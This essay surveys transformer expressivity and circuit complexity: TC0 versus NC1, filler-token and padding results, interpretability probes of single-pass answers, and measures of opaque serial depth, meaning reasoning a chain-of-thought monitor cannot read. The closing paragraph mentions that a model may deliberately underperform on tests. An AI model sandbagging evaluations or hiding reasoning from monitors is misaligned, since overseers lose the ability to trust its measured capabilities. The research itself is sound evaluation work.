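TC0 ≠ NC1 is unproven, and one might take the success of neural networks as evidence against it. Fortnow made a related argument in Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025). Non-uniform circuits can have a completely different design for each input length. Fortnow had long considered this freedom a technicality that rarely helps, but neural networks changed his mind. Training is a long computation done in advance, and the resulting weights act as such a circuit. Theorists use TC0 as a rough model of neural networks, so he concluded that TC0 circuits are far more powerful than anyone would have expected.

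Fortnow wrote that finding all of P in TC0 would be incredibly surprising, and he did not claim that TC0 equals NC1. His argument is about expectations, and it is reasonable within that limit. Few people in 2015 would have guessed how much a hundred-layer network can do.

However, it is weak evidence about the two classes. A commenter on the post asked why constant depth is the right model when larger networks tend to have more layers. The reply conceded that asymptotic theory is hard to match with real systems, and added that "shallow" still means hundreds of layers. For an input of a million tokens, log2 n is only about 20. A network with hundreds of layers therefore has enough layers for logarithmic depth on any input it will ever receive, so we can infer little from its abilities about what constant depth can achieve.

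Another commenter suggested that the real surprise is how well training finds good circuits, since AI had so far solved only the kinds of problems that people can solve. Many of the most impressive results also came from models that write long reasoning before they answer, and TC0 does not describe that process.

A test result is evidence about whether TC0 equals NC1 only to the extent that it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose someone assigns a 5% probability to TC0 = NC1 and sees an 80-layer model track 1,000 shuffles without a mistake. If the classes are equal, some constant-depth method exists, though perhaps not one that fits into 80 layers. If they differ, parallel composition still needs only ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles, which can fit into 80 layers. The result is about equally likely either way, so the probability should stay at about 5%. The same is true of any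 success at a length n where log2 n rounds fit into the network.

Success would be stronger evidence of a new method if the inputs were too long for the network to solve by composition. A six-layer network that completed one round of composition per layer would have to merge ten shuffles at a time to track a million, and a lookup table for merging ten shuffles would need about 6 × 10^20 entries. If the network had no hidden serial steps, reliable success on random sequences of a million shuffles would be hard to explain without a new method.

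Even then, the score would mainly be a reason to look inside the network. Researchers would settle the question if they could extract the method, state it for all lengths and prove it correct. The experiments so far give no sign of such a method, since the trained networks needed more layers for longer sequences, even on solvable groups.

### Lower bounds for transformers without a conjecture

Some limits on transformers are already proven. One follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's uniform circuits. Because a single program can print these circuits using very little memory, a computer can evaluate them with memory that grows only as log n. A classic theorem shows that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved with logarithmic memory, such as deciding which player can force a win from a given Othello position on an n-by-n board. So no uniform family of fixed-depth transformers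 can solve this problem in one forward pass for every n. But this result doesn't cover networks with unrelated weights for each input length, and the Othello problem is much harder than tracking cups.

Other limits come from restricting the network, as in Kozachinskiy and colleagues' result on parity with one layer and Feng and colleagues' result on multiplication with fixed precision. Transformers with constant depth, polynomial width and a fixed number of bits per value are in AC0, so the proofs from the 1980s apply to them.

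A third kind of proof counts how much information a layer can collect. Suppose a prompt contains two tables f and g with n entries each, one token per entry, followed by a number x, and the model has to give g(f(x)). In a one-layer model, the last position's attention query depends only on x, so what it collects from g can't depend on f(x). To be able to answer for every possible value of f(x), it has to collect enough to reconstruct all of g, which takes n·log2 n bits. If the layer has 32 heads, and each one delivers 128 numbers and a total at 16 bits each, it collects about 66,000 bits. Such a model must fail on some tables once they have more than about 5,300 entries, whatever its weights are. A second layer removes the problem, because the model can look up f(x) first.

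*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends this type of result to any constant number of layers. It covers transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. For every constant L, it describes a chain of lookups that L layers can complete only if the model's dimension grows as a power of the input length n. With L + 1 layers, an exponentially smaller dimension is enough. The proof limits how much information the positions can exchange in each layer. The paper also proves, again without relying on a conjecture, that reasoning tokens make some tasks exponentially easier.

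These bounds are weak at realistic sizes because the exponent on n shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, L. Even if the exponent were as large as 2^−L, a model with ten layers and a million tokens would need a dimension of only about 1.01, and real models have dimensions in the thousands.

The task also has a fixed number of lookups for each L, so it is in TC0. Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem therefore limits narrow transformers on a task that wider ones of the same depth might solve. The conjecture, if true, would mean that no polynomially wide transformer of any fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem.

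An unconditional proof of that stronger statement would separate TC0 from NC1. A transformer whose width may grow polynomially can copy the whole input into one position, then use each feed-forward network to compute one level of a threshold circuit, so if no such transformer can track five cups, no TC0 circuit can either. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for ordinary feed-forward networks. Proving that yes/no functions of bits require more and more layers, at limited precision and polynomial size, would give an explicit function outside TC0.

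## Large language models that answer at once

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and the researchers who trained them knew the number of layers and the training data. Someone who tests a commercial language model usually knows neither, and the model may have reasoned in text that the tester can't see. Tests of these models also rarely involve long series of shuffles. They more often use math problems or questions that chain two or three facts.

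In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published two sets of measurements of how well language models answer without reasoning tokens. Recent models did better at math when the prompt repeated the problem or contained meaningless filler. They could also answer some questions that chain two or three facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes the results for several Gemini and Claude models. With 300 counting tokens (1 2 3 and so on) as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact chains rose from 18% to 34%.

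### Facts, sums and equations

Brauer and colleagues ran similar tests on models whose internal vectors they could read. Their main subjects were DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open Chinese models with about 60 layers each. They asked four kinds of question:

- one fact plus a given number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
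- a letter of a name that the model has to recall first, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- a value in a system of equations, such as 3da − 79 if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21

The researchers told the model to answer immediately, with no explanation, and gave it five solved examples. In the filler condition, a row of dots, numbers or letters stood between the question and the word "Answer". Unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 had reinforcement training for long reasoning, so the researchers began its reply with an empty reasoning section, which left only the answer to write. For the one-fact questions, they kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked about them separately.

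| Question | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
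| Equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2 received easier equations than DeepSeek V3, so their scores on that task are not comparable. A fourth model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on sums of two facts, but the net gain was only about three points, so it must also have made many correct answers wrong.

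None of these tasks comes near the limit in the theorems. The equations need four operations in sequence (multiply, add, multiply, add), and a 60-layer model could do these one at a time. A constant-depth circuit can also do them, because the number of operations is fixed.

The failures are more puzzling, because DeepSeek V3 got 46% of the combined questions wrong without filler, even though it could recall the single facts and adding a two-digit number is easy. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also looks at why models fail on chains of facts when they can recall each fact, and examines whether they work through the chain layer by layer.

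### How meaningless tokens can help

Filler dots make the prompt longer, giving the model more positions where it can compute something about the question. This adds parallel work but no serial stages. In a 60-layer model, a result might go from the question to the first dot in layer 10, to the fifth dot in layer 20 and to the answer position in layer 50, but no such route can have more than 60 stages.

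Filler dots had no effect when Brauer and colleagues put them before the question, because the dots couldn't attend to a question that came after them.

Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself, and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Each dot the model writes takes another forward pass, but this adds no serial steps if the next token is going to be a dot in any case, because reading it back gives the model no new information. The intermediate results stay in the vectors, where they can only move up through the layers. This argument fails if the model can choose between filler tokens or decide when to stop, because its choice can then carry a result back to the bottom layer.

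In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that room for extra parallel computation can help a transformer. They used a version of 3SUM, which is in TC0. The model must decide whether any three strings in a list of digit strings add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. With 12 strings of three digits each, a four-layer transformer scored 100% with filler tokens and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

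One possible method uses each dot to check a different one of the 66 pairs among the 12 strings. In one layer, the dot adds up its pair, and in the next it checks whether a third string brings the sum to zero. The answer position then only has to check whether this happened for any dot. The checks can all run at once because no pair depends on another.

One weakness of the comparison is that the network with filler also trained on examples with the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone, with 14 strings, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. In eight of nine runs, adding written examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. So the network needed both the filler and examples of a parallel method. The network without filler may also have had the capacity for 12 strings. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical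 estimate that small transformers could handle lists of up to 10,000 strings, though they consider it far too generous.

Repeating the question works in a similar way. The vectors for its opening words can't reflect what comes later, but every position in a second copy can draw on the whole question. Pfau and colleagues tested this with lists of digit strings in which a random shift disguised every digit. The key to the shifts came at the end, and the task was to count the pairs that add up to zero. The best network scored 78.7% when it answered right after the key and 93.6% when the disguised list was repeated between the key and the answer.

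Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, assuming a slightly idealized form of attention. Blank tokens can't take these transformers beyond TC0 because the circuit translation still gives a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit when the input is polynomially longer.

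The new result is that transformers with blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Any problem in this class can be described by a logical formula about positions in the input, such as "there are positions i, j and k whose entries add up to zero". The proof gives each combination of positions its own blank token, which for 12 entries and three variables means 12³ = 1,728 tokens. Each token checks whether the innermost part of the formula holds for its combination. Attention then counts the combinations for which it holds, which is enough to evaluate "there is", "for all" and "for most". Each level of the formula takes one layer, and the number of levels doesn't depend on the length of the input.

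So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial amount of filler will let a fixed-depth transformer track five cups at every length. But Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that padded transformers can solve every problem in TC1 if they repeat a block of layers about log n times. TC1 is the class with threshold circuits of logarithmic depth, and it contains NC1, so these transformers can track five cups at every length.

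*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results still hold under most changes to the assumptions. The main exceptions are changes to depth and numerical precision.

### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer and reads off the most probable tokens.

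For sums of two facts, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually still readable, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

For the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler. With filler, they were spread over the dots instead of all being at the answer position. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Processing with filler therefore looks like an ordinary single pass with more positions to compute in, though Brauer and colleagues base this on a visual comparison for one task.

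To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied the attention keys and values stored at the dots from one question into a second question, which had different facts but the same number to add. With 100 dots, the typical rank of the first question's answer among all possible next tokens rose from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

This shows that the answer depends on what is stored at the dots, but it doesn't establish that the fact is stored there. Both questions add the same number, so copying a finished sum would have had the same effect as copying the fact. Question pairs that add different numbers would distinguish these two possibilities. If the donor question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the receiving question adds 40, copying the fact should give 35 + 40 = 75, while copying the sum should give 35 + 93 = 128.

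A follow-up on sums of two facts suggests that copying the filler positions has an effect because they carry the facts. With 50 dots, the first number was readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Copying only those 12 produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had very little effect.

### The last letter of Haryana's capital

The capital of Haryana is Chandigarh, so the answer to the letter question is h. If a model gives this answer at once, most of the candidate explanations are still possible.

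The task takes only two lookups, so it isn't hard in the sense of the theorems. A 60-layer model is also deep enough to find the capital in its lower layers and the letter in its upper ones, without any shortcut.

But the model might have answered without retrieving Chandigarh. Training text could link the two ends of the chain directly, for example in a quiz that asks for this letter. Such links are probably rare for letters. They are a bigger problem for questions like the one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which Brauer and colleagues quote from earlier work. Articles about Stevie Wonder's mother may well mention the song, and a model that has learned to associate the two can answer without identifying the singer. The number of possible questions doesn't rule out memorized answers here, since the test draws on only 367 places.

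The model could also guess from the type of answer. If it registers only that the answer is the last letter of a capital, it might output "a", which is right for Accra, Canberra and Lima. If it also registers India, it might choose between "h", "r" and "d", the last letters of the common endings -garh, -pur and -abad. The success of these shortcut heuristics depends on the task distribution. If half the capitals in a test ended in "a", the first guess would be right half the time and could be mistaken for knowledge of the capitals. Brauer and colleagues removed one shortcut by leaving out places that share most of their name with their capital. A tester can measure how much guessing still helps by scoring a rule that always gives the most common last letter.

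The internal evidence favours two lookups. When the models answered letter questions correctly with filler, the name of the city or element was among the two most prominent decoded words in 67% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for Kimi K2, counting both English and Chinese. A direct link from Haryana to h wouldn't need the name. However, a model may represent Chandigarh whenever it reads about Haryana and then not use it, just as CodeLlama stored removal marks at the box number that had no effect on its answers.

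Brauer and colleagues didn't try their copying experiment on the letter questions. A good version would take the donor vectors from a question about the second letter of Rajasthan's capital, Jaipur. For the Haryana question, the model should then output "r", the last letter of Jaipur, if the copied vectors encode the name, or "a" if they encode a finished answer.

Depth can matter in practice even for a question with two steps. According to Brauer and colleagues, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models identify the middle link of a chain in early layers and look up the next fact in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model sometimes finds the middle link only after the layers that could use it have run. The theorems don't predict such failures, since a different set of weights could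 avoid them.

### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much serial computation fits into one pass, because layers differ from model to model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a finer measure, opaque serial depth. They treat everything between a model's input and output as a single circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens of a written chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

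Each gate performs a simple operation on one or two numbers, so adding up n numbers takes log2 n levels. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its activation function, which takes 2 levels.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds them (2 levels) and applies its activation function (1 level), for a total of 4.
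3. The output multiplies and adds four values, which takes 3 levels.

The depth is at most 9, and it might be less because a shallower circuit could exist. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from the circuit that the network's design implies. They did this by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest input each one supports.

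| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that automates the calculation, with results about 28% higher. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters (such models use only some of their parameters for each token). They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth, but their example has only 28 layers, which may account for much of the difference.

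In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) change two parts of the definition. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they limit the circuit to 10^26 gates. Some limit is necessary, because a large enough lookup table can replace any network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues required the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of parameters, which has no clear meaning for a single network. Sheffield and colleagues also count a token as readable only if the model learned its meaning from human text or similar material and later training did not turn it into a code for something else.

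Under these rules, the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. Its 22 layers with short-range attention contribute 73 levels each, its four layers with full attention 79 each, and the choice of the output token 32. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of text, the bound is roughly

L·(4·log2 d + log2 S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up.

The formula confirms that filler hardly affects depth. For a model with 60 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, the bound on depth is about 4,620 levels on a prompt of 200 tokens. Adding 300 dots raises it to about 4,680, and the extra levels come from adding up longer lists.

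Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised to find a closed one with more than twice that. Other designs could be much deeper. Repeating all the layers k times multiplies the depth by k. If a model feeds its final vector back in as its next input, without turning it into a token, each step adds the depth of a full pass, so a thousand steps multiply the depth by a thousand.

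### Why an upper bound doesn't show the depth used

Most of the 4,490 levels in the bound for Gemma 3 1B belong to long sums inside matrix multiplications, and the model has 26 layers, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning. The bound also depends on how levels are counted, as the two bounds for this model show.

Some of the depth may be useless for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute 12,200 levels of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth to a normalization routine that runs twice per layer. Each run takes only 16 numbers as input and uses no learned parameters. They regard the model's high figure as a flaw in their definition of depth.

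The bound depends only on the architecture and the length of the question, so one can calculate it before training, and a network with random weights has the same bound as the finished model. Two models can have the same bound even if one finds h by way of Chandigarh and the other uses a memorized link, which takes far less of its depth.

Filler tokens did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks in 2023, but they helped several models from 2025. The depth of open models grew little in those years. If the same is true of closed models, the newer ones must have learned in training to use a similar depth better.

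If a task requires a longer path than the upper bound for one pass, a model that solves it must have used more than one pass. This is little help in practice, because the bounds for real models are in the thousands and theorists can't yet prove that specific tasks need paths that long.

### What an outside tester needs to know

A short reply isn't evidence of a single pass. Mozer and colleagues asked two versions of Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to respond to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". Both answered "lower" to a first guess of 60. The fast version did so without writing anything else. The thinking version had first written several sentences, in which it chose 42. (It then answered "lower" to a guess of 42 as well.)

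Before calling an answer the product of one forward pass, a tester needs to know:

- **Hidden text.** The model must not have written anything between the prompt and the answer, including calls to a calculator or search engine. An instruction to answer at once isn't enough, because some models in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test reasoned anyway. A limit of one output token works only if it also covers text that the user can't see.
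- **The length of the answer in tokens.** This depends on the model's vocabulary, so the same number may take one token in one model and three in another.
- **Repeated layers.** Mozer and colleagues list several methods that repeat layers of a finished model only when it runs, so even published weights don't settle how many layers an answer went through. In some designs the number of repetitions varies with the input.
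- **State that passes between tokens.** Recurrent layers, vectors that the model feeds back to itself and stored memories can all carry earlier work into the pass that produces the answer.
- **The complete prompt.** An operator's hidden instructions, search results or notes from earlier conversations may contain the answer or one of the steps.
- **The exact model and settings.** In Baherwani and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-397B scored higher through an outside provider than on the researchers' own servers.

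A researcher running an open model can check all of this. For a closed model, testers depend on the developer, who may disclose very little. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's Astra repeats its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, they can't work out how many serial steps Astra takes per token.

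A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer at once, or may deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning on similar questions could bring out that ability, but it could also teach the model a new method. A low score without reasoning tokens is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do in one pass, and a score after heavy fine-tuning may not apply to the model in use.
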